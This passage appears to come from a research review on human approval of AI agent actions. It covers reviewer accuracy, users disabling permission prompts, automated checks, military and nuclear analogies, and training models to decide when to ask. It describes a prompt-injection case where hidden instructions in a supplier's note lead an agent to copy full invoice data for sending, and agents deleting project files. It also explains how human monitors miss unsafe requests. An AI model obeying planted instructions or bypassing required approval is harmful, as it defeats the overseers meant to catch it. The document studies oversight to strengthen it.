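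Both options were defensible, so 86% is not an error rate. But it raises a problem for permission requests, because a reviewer who mostly adopts the agent's argument adds little protection. A request may get a more independent answer if it presents the agent's findings without arguing for approval.

### Better evidence and longer reviews

Sometimes an approver can't see the danger in the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

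Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to review, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
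| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display took less time than the log and seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but that further reduction could have been due to chance. Reviewers using this display still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

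Whether the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates in the table still apply. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the best display would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also add 4.7 hours of review and lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That is about an hour and a half of review and 19 wrong refusals for each additional unsafe action stopped, which could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

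The catch rates would probably be lower if unsafe requests were that rare. Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but the volunteers also had a reason to keep looking, because half of their requests were unsafe on average.

People can catch a fair number of problems in a few seconds if the request makes them plain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Of these people, 21% approved a public post saying the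 user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of them may have wanted the call, so their approval was not necessarily a lapse of attention.

Reducing the number of requests did not by itself make people more careful. In another group, an AI model approved eight routine actions, leaving participants with 10 decisions instead of 18. They approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Participants took about 11 minutes on average to complete the study, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

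More time doesn't help if the request leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run an installation script can look routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The user would have to open the script to judge it, and seeing only the command gives them no reason to.

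### When help comes too late

The Chinese company Alibaba tested human supervision of an AI agent in its customer service in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 text chats handled by 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that answered standard questions, while they continued to handle other questions themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent.

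The agent did not need approval for each reply. Workers took over when monitoring software flagged a problem or when they chose to. On the standard questions, introducing the agent shortened chats by about 15% and lowered the average customer rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within a week.

The researchers then divided the 11,069 chats that the agent had handled according to whether and why a worker took over. They compared each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

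| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Change in length | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 954 | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | +10% | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
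| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper reports a 40.8% increase in chat length for frustrated customers. The 0.408 is a coefficient from a model of the logarithm of chat length, so it corresponds to an increase of 50%. The table converts all four length figures the same way.

Human help was worth the extra time when the AI agent had met a technical problem it could not solve. Customers then gave about the same ratings, and came back about as often, as they would have if a person had helped them throughout. But when the agent called in a worker because the customer was frustrated, the chat took one and a half times as long and both measures were worse.

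These takeovers tended to come late, after the customer had become unhappy. The workers also seemed to put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and did less to seek information and offer solutions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as beyond repair. Pay may also have mattered, since workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, while Alibaba paid for the standard chats by volume.

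The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of late takeovers. Alibaba assigned workers to the agent at random, but it could not randomize which customers became frustrated. The software picked out customers who were already unhappy, and the researchers compared them with customers who had similar questions and histories, many of whom were probably easier to please. Customers also rated only 17% of chats. Still, workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results, which supports the researchers' view that timing matters.

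An agent that asks for approval can still ask too late, after the situation has deteriorated. The person then has a harder decision and less left to save, and a faster answer cannot restore what was lost before the request.

### Measuring the reviewers

Organisations often know what share of requests their reviewers approve, but they can't tell from that whether the reviews work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Suppose that 3% of the requests were bad. Someone who read everything and refused only the bad ones would approve 97%. Someone who refused every thirty-third request without reading any would also approve 97%, but would catch only about 3% of the bad ones.

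A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March. By August, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Refusal rates are more useful in comparisons. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge. But they may reject a plan because it is inconvenient, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. An organisation can learn more by randomly assigning similar requests to its reviewers. If one reviewer refuses 8% and another refuses 0.5%, at least one of them is getting many decisions wrong.

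Review times can show that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a 300-word request in two seconds. But the average can mislead. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of nine requests and three minutes on the tenth averages about 20 seconds. That pattern could be sensible if only the tenth was risky, so the organisation should compare the times for risky and routine requests.

A long review can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, but their success in finding defects varied considerably.

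Planted test cases directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests periodically giving reviewers proposals that contain a material error, with software ready to intercept any they approve. It also recommends tracking review times and how often people edit or reject proposals. If the records show that reviewers approve by reflex, the agent no longer counts under the framework as one whose important actions a person approves, even if the software still requires a click.

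It takes many tests to judge one person. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If the reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one in every 100 is a test, collecting those 20 results would take 40 working days. More frequent tests give an answer sooner, but they also teach reviewers to expect errors. This may help keep them alert, but the organisation should not assume that they will stay alert when the tests stop. It should also run some tests when reviewers are busy, since a catch rate from a quiet morning may not hold during an emergency.

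The tests should include requests that reviewers ought to approve, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. With both error rates, the organisation can recalculate how long it is worth waiting for an answer. If administrators catch 60% of harmful restarts and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones, the break-even wait in the restart example is 3.4 minutes. If fatigue cuts their catch rate to 20%, the break-even wait falls to 11 seconds.

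## Do slow approvals lead people to grant autonomy?

An organisation has good reason to stop asking reviewers for approval if it finds them slow and careless. But people may also stop because they are tired of waiting, without checking how well the reviews work. The claim to test is that waiting causes people to remove an approval step they would otherwise have kept.

Waits for approval can be long, frequent or both. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 pm. It worked until 5 am and left him three sets of code changes. If it had stopped for permission at 10:15 pm and he hadn't checked until 8 am, that one request would have delayed the work by nearly ten hours. An engineer at the screen could answer 100 requests at five seconds each in less than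 nine minutes, but would have to interrupt other work 100 times.

Several other things could also lead people to drop approvals, and each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Delay | More people drop approvals when answers take longer, even if the number of requests stays the same |
| Fatigue | More people drop approvals when requests are more frequent, even if each answer takes only a moment |
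| Growing trust | People drop approvals after a run of good work and restore them after a bad mistake |
| Better models | Many users drop approvals soon after a new model comes out |
| Changed defaults | The share without approvals jumps on the date of the change, mostly among people who never chose a setting |

The main studies of coding agents provide only indirect evidence on whether slow approvals lead people to grant autonomy, because none included an experiment that isolated the effect of delay. A company could run one by sending approval requests to the phones of half its users, so that they answered sooner, while keeping the agent and the number of requests the same. If delay matters, fewer people in that half should turn approvals off.

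### Permission settings in coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests growing trust. It also notes that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken time to set it up.

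Part of the rise could also come from who keeps using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically. If 12 of those 20 reach 750 sessions but only 16 of the other 80 do, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 43% without anyone changing a setting. The 12 might have reached 750 sessions because they had bigger projects. The study reports rates by experience, which does not show how many individuals switched.

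Better models do not seem to be the whole explanation. Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so only a small number of very long runs changed much. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models or more skilful users could explain those changes at least as well as impatience.

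Data on agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models seem more consistent with delay as a cause. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, or because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, bring harder tasks. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

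Skill is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions, compared with 140% before adjustment. Experts therefore hand over more work at a time even with similar models and tasks. But users may have approved some of those actions one by one, so more actions per instruction don't necessarily mean more autonomy.

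In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on users' permission settings. Users started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

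Many of these rules may allow more than users intended, since some users may only have wanted to stop one repeated question. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python command, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. It is unclear from the post whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who had written rules. Even if they cover only the rule-writers, about 24% of all users had in effect given up approval for shell commands.

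OpenAI describes the same behaviour among users of Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that frequent stops frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. Some users respond by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, and others write rules that are too broad. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

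Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many users switched modes, or whether those who faced more stops were more likely to switch, so their explanation is informed but untested. The same habits appeared at two companies, which makes a quirk of one product a less likely cause. But both companies were introducing an automated reviewer to replace manual approval, so both had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

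### The reasons users give

Some users complain about time. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would just test the result without reading anything. Other reasons for loosening oversight were unrelated to waiting. In the accompanying survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Even someone in no hurry might drop approvals there, because mistakes can do less harm.

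*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a permission tool with 16 users. Before the test, 13 of them said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read the prompts carefully. The tool made it easier to grant permission within limits, and participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time with it, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The nuisance of answering prompts may lead people to look for ways to avoid them, but how much autonomy they grant also depends on the choices the software offers.

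*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, 35% for a clearer view of what the agent was doing, 34% for limits on what it could do, and 19% for ways to undo or contain mistakes. Quicker approvals were not a main category. This is weak evidence against the idea that slow approvals lead people to grant autonomy, because the developers were describing what would make autonomy acceptable and could still find current approvals too slow.

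How much autonomy developers gave seemed to depend more on their own habits than on the kind of work. Differences between individuals accounted for 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1%. The rest came from other sources, including measurement error. This suggests that the kind of work alone does not determine how much waiting people will accept.

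Trust does not fully explain the survey results either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. If carelessness came mainly from trust, people who knew about the problems should have been more careful. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The number of requests each developer had to answer might explain the gap, but they did not measure it. Approving actions without reading them closely is different from turning approvals off, though both leave the agent with little human review.

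Accident reports are also incomplete evidence. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. The paper attributes their choice to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session, but it collected only reports of problems, so it cannot show how common that reason is among all users. Some users were also blocked rather than delayed. One turned off file-deletion protection in the code editor Cursor so that the agent could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

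### When the company changes the setting

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans used an automated check by default instead of manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps the following week. People who had chosen a different setting kept it. Later figures on autonomy are harder to interpret because someone who never opened the settings now counts as having given up manual approval.

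Delay was one of Anthropic's reasons for introducing the automated check. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions with the automated check as it did under the old default. But paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had also missed most of the dangerous commands, so the company had reason to replace manual approval even if nobody had minded the wait.

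Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Less waiting may explain some of the difference, but the customers who adopted the check early may already have been the most active. The post does not compare them with similar customers who kept manual approval.

Two older decisions are better evidence that slow approvals lead people to grant autonomy than a gradual rise among thousands of users with different projects. The Electric Elves team let its agents decide after five minutes because unanswered questions had kept colleagues waiting, and Waymo reduced its cars' requests for confirmation after the San Francisco backlog. In both cases, the designers saw the harm from waiting, changed the same system soon afterwards and gave the delay as a reason.

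### People who keep the approval step

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do not always want to hurry past a decision. Anthropic also found that people interrupt the agent more as they gain experience. New users interrupt 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users interrupt around 9%. The company concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

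The interruption figures only partly support that conclusion. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give missing technical context or a correction, which suggests active supervision. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Someone who has turned off approvals cannot refuse a request, so they have to interrupt to stop an action. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, so it offers no protection during an unattended overnight run.

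Many people stop approving some actions by hand but keep approving others. The Nuro engineer uses the automated check for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they are sent. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health does not let the agent send messages to other people without his approval. Vorwerck chose these customers to promote the automated check, so their decision to keep some manual approvals is especially informative.

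Companies that make agents keep some approvals too. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI confines the agent to a restricted environment and requires approval before it contacts an unfamiliar internet domain, according to *Running Codex safely*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

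Experiments also show that people do not always avoid being asked. In Yan's study, participants who could set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them. But they were supervising a short simulated day and had no project of their own that could be delayed. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged people to think and rely less on automation. A short pause can therefore improve a decision, but only while people leave it switched on.

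### Drones that lose their radio link

In the war in Ukraine, pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones using live video sent by radio. The link often fails close to the target, where the drone flies low behind hills or buildings and the defenders have jammers, so the pilot's instructions may not reach it. In a February 2025 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming only one of the causes.

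Autonomous terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. The pilot marks the target while the video still works. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it over the last few hundred metres. The pilot still chooses the target, but cannot call off the attack after the link fails, even if a civilian walks into view.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a successful strike would take between one and two drones on average instead of about seven. The figures aren't from a controlled comparison, and crews may have used the better drones on easier targets. Even a much smaller improvement would give an army a strong reason to use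 the software.

Terminal guidance was still a small part of the war in 2025. That July, the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so the kits could equip fewer than 1% of them. Other companies sold similar equipment, but most FPV drones probably still needed a pilot to steer them until impact.

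Terminal guidance can finish an attack after a pilot marks the target, but it is not enough if the drone has no link to its pilot for the whole flight. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. This was one side's description of an enemy weapon, and it did not establish how often the drone selected targets alone or how often it was right.

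Jamming clearly helped cause this shift, since the software takes over when the pilot loses control. Another cause was that terminal guidance helps less skilled pilots hit a moving target, which would be useful to an army even if its radios always worked.

Jamming also led both armies to adopt a technology that keeps the pilot in control. From 2024, Russia and then Ukraine used growing numbers of drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly. Radio jammers cannot break this link, so the pilot can steer the drone or turn it away until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its wide use shows that armies can sometimes overcome jamming without autonomy.

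### Nuclear orders given in advance

American presidents faced a similar problem in the Cold War, because a Soviet attack might kill them or cut their communications before they could order a response. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without a further order, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Commanders could act if "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a decision by the president or a successor. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published declassified records of the policy in 1998 and 2001.

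This practice, called predelegation, is a form of pre-authorisation. The order's wording is good evidence that Eisenhower adopted it because of delay and lost communications. If he had simply trusted his commanders to decide, he would not have needed to limit their authority to cases where he could not decide in time.

Predelegation also made an unauthorised or mistaken war more likely. In January 1961, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still kept the arrangement, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964.

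In October 1968, Johnson narrowed the orders that gave advance permission to retaliate when nobody could reach the president. Until then, they had called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States, even if that attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons. The new orders called for a conventional response to a conventional attack.

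In 1962 Kennedy also ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not arm them without a code from higher command, even though the code might arrive too late. The Navy did not put comparable locks on its missile submarines until the 1990s, partly because it could not count on reaching a submerged crew. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the dilemma that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Predelegation reduces the risk that weapons will go unused when the president wants them used, but it increases the risk that they will be used when the president does not. Faster communications can reduce both risks.

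### How much is causal?

Lost communications almost certainly caused nuclear predelegation and were a major cause of terminal guidance in drones. A commander or drone that could not get an answer often had to act alone or not at all, whereas a coding agent can nearly always get an answer, even if it has to wait until morning. The military cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a prompt that takes ten seconds to answer leads people to grant autonomy.

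Frequent approval requests from coding agents probably cause some people to turn approvals off. Users give this as their reason, and two competing companies describe the same behaviour. The evidence that long waits have this effect is weaker. It is most convincing for overnight or background work, where one unanswered request can waste hours.

The data are not enough to estimate the size of either effect. The rise from 20% to over 40% in Anthropic's study may reflect a mix of impatience, trust, skill, the time users took to find the settings and the loss of less committed users, so it is only correlational evidence about waiting. Waiting could have a large effect on people who leave agents running unattended and a small one on those who sit at the screen, but a company would have to vary the waiting time experimentally to find out.

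## How do AI models themselves choose between asking and acting?

When people turn approvals off, the model must decide more often whether to stop and ask. Even with approvals on, the software usually requires approval for only certain kinds of action and leaves the rest to the model. Developers try to shape these decisions by writing down how a model should behave and training it to behave that way.

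### What developers want

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, acknowledges that stopping for human input during a long task can waste a lot of time. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to limit the delay, such as sending a person a question while continuing with useful work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

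Anthropic lists checking in more often than a simple task requires among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful. It also wants Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

If Claude thinks it should depart from what people want, it should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. Anthropic's reasons for this also apply in emergencies. Claude often lacks context, cannot always check what it is told, and someone may be trying to deceive it. An agent that sees memory running out may not know that an engineer is already fixing the problem. A chain of plausible steps can also lead to a harmful conclusion, and many copies of the same model can make the same mistake.

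Anthropic also sets a few limits that Claude may not weigh against anything else. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to stop someone else from carrying out a bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts bad results in such extreme cases to keep Claude's behaviour predictable.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, or if it finds a new opportunity they might want. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

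Both reasons to check still apply when a reply is slow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model should therefore not skip a required approval just because it calculates that acting sooner would do more good.

Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 update lets users override OpenAI's principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which they previously could not do. A user in a hurry could now tell the model to be less careful about side effects, though Mowshowitz notes that this may change little in practice.

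Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is stricter and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft focuses on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). If the rules require approval for a restart and no administrator replies, the model has to let the service crash. It could still redirect visitors if the rules allowed that, so the harm from a slow reply depends heavily on which interim actions someone permitted beforehand.

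All three documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Training a model to ask

Written guidance doesn't settle how a model can learn when a question is worth asking. Overman and Bayati tried to teach this with the Oversight Game, which they used to train an agent to ask near lava. The training changes only a layer that decides when to involve a person, and the agent's underlying behaviour stays fixed.

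At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses either to *trust* the agent or to *oversee* it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. The human cannot stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

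Overman and Bayati prove their main result for a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, the value that each side expects to get is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and neither side can change its own private part:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour

They also make an "ask-burden" assumption. They describe it as asking being a burden on the agent, but the formal condition is that the private part of the human's payoff does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting without asking. This would be false for a manager who learns about suppliers mainly by answering the agent's questions.

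Their first theorem is that, under certain assumptions, an agent that becomes more autonomous for its own benefit does not harm the human. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the shared part must have risen, because the agent cannot change its private part. The human's private part is assumed not to fall, so the human is at least as well off as before.

The theorem covers a change in one situation while the human's behaviour stays the same, and an extension covers a series of such changes. The theorem does not show that real people and AI systems meet its conditions. A designer can meet them by giving both sides the same reward, but then anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. "Benefit" means whatever the reward measures, so if the designer leaves the payment data that a restart might destroy out of the reward, the theorem's guarantee does not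 cover that data.

Small differences between the two sides' rewards can weaken the guarantee a great deal. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the agent's switch to playing could lower the human's value by up to

4κ/(1 − γ)

where γ is a number below 1 that determines how much future rewards count. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 40, when stepping into lava in the grid experiment counted as a loss of 50. This is a worst case, but it matters for delay because the agent and the human may not bear the same cost. An agent that training penalises for every minute of waiting may gain by acting alone even when its user would have been happy to wait.

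The second theorem assumes a shared reward with penalties for asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. If the two sides can avoid all unsafe actions, one of the safe ways to act requires the least oversight. Once they reach it, neither side can reduce oversight further by changing only its own behaviour without making the system unsafe. This result is of little use unless the designer lists the unsafe actions correctly.

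The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this arrangement. Suppose the agent never asks and the human never oversees. If only the agent changes and starts asking, the human still trusts it, so the question achieves nothing and adds a penalty. If only the human changes and starts overseeing, there are no questions to answer. Neither can improve the result alone, so they can get stuck there however dangerous the agent's actions are. A tired reviewer and an agent that has learned not to ask could get stuck the same way.

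A further theorem limits how much oversight can reduce performance on the original task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the agent's usual behaviour, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). This limit can be loose too, since with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it is 10, which equals the whole reward for reaching the goal in the grid.

### Results from the Oversight Game

In the grid experiment, the agent first learned an efficient route, which Overman and Bayati then blocked with lava at three points. The rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both sides intervened about half the time at first, and this rate fell to 28.2%. The agent still asked permission for more than one step in four, which would be far too many if each answer took minutes.

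Asking and overseeing together carried a penalty of 0.2, compared with 50 for entering lava. Ignoring any detour, a check was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of entering lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. If waiting for the answer had added a penalty of 5, the threshold would have risen to 10.4 points. An agent trained where asking carries almost no penalty may therefore ask far too often once real people take time to reply. To avoid this, its training would have to include slow answers and some sign of when to expect them.

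Overman and Bayati also tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock without saying exactly which guests or for how long. The researchers trained two language models with about 30 billion parameters each, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

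Across ten training runs, the average test score rose from around −20 to 8.4. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. If each task has five safe steps, the agent would ask roughly one unnecessary question every five tasks.

The agent did well at telling risky steps from routine ones, but the test made supervision unusually reliable. Whenever the agent asked for oversight at a risky step and the simulated human provided it, the next step was safe. Real reviewers approve many dangerous requests, as the experiments with planted commands show. The test also had no deadlines, so the agent never had to choose between a risky action and a harmful delay.

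### Do models ask less when asking costs more?

An agent that weighs asking against acting should ask less often as the downside of asking grows. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested this with six models that can read images and text. Each model watched a simulated robot arm fail to pick up or find an object. It could then choose a repair based on its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what had gone wrong.

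A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot then has to make the correct one, for a total of 11. A question initially costs 3. The person, played by a script, names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the model's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

acting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*

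asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*

A model that is right 40% of the time should ask, because acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4. A model that is right 80% of the time should act, at a cost of 3.0 instead of 4.8. The two are equal when *p* is about 59%, and this threshold changes with the price of a question:

| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of a correct diagnosis is below | Best choice for a model that is right 32% of the time |
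|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Ask |
| 3 | 59% | Ask |
| 6 | 24% | Act |
| 10 | Never ask | Act |

The accuracy in the last column is roughly what the two most thoroughly tested models achieved when the robot dropped an object. At that accuracy, they should have stopped asking once the penalty for a question exceeded about 5.3.

None of the six models followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, whatever the price. InternVL3 asked less as the price rose, but still asked 77% of the time when it should never have asked. Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the price was low. Cosmos-Reason2's behaviour changed with the wording of the instructions, but not with the price.

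Pathak and Krishna measured each model's regret, meaning its extra cost per failure compared with always asking or always acting, whichever was better given the model's accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL, regret was at most 1.3 when a question cost 1 or 3, but rose to between 4.6 and 6.3 when it cost 10. Llama 3.2 had the opposite problem, with regret of up to 5.05 when a question cost 1. For both models, the highest regret equaled the cost of about half a wrong repair per failure.

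Telling the models the exact rule did not help, because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. When the robot dropped an object, Qwen2.5-VL always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it had answered that the cause could not be determined. Cosmos-Reason2 asked only 11% of the time when told to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold. The break-even rule for waiting has the same weakness if an agent applies it using its own confidence.

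The models' apparent caution was also unreliable. When "cannot be determined" was the last option in a list, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object. When the researchers moved it to the top, the model chose it only 3% to 6% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the first version could have mistaken the effect of option order for good judgement about when to hold back.

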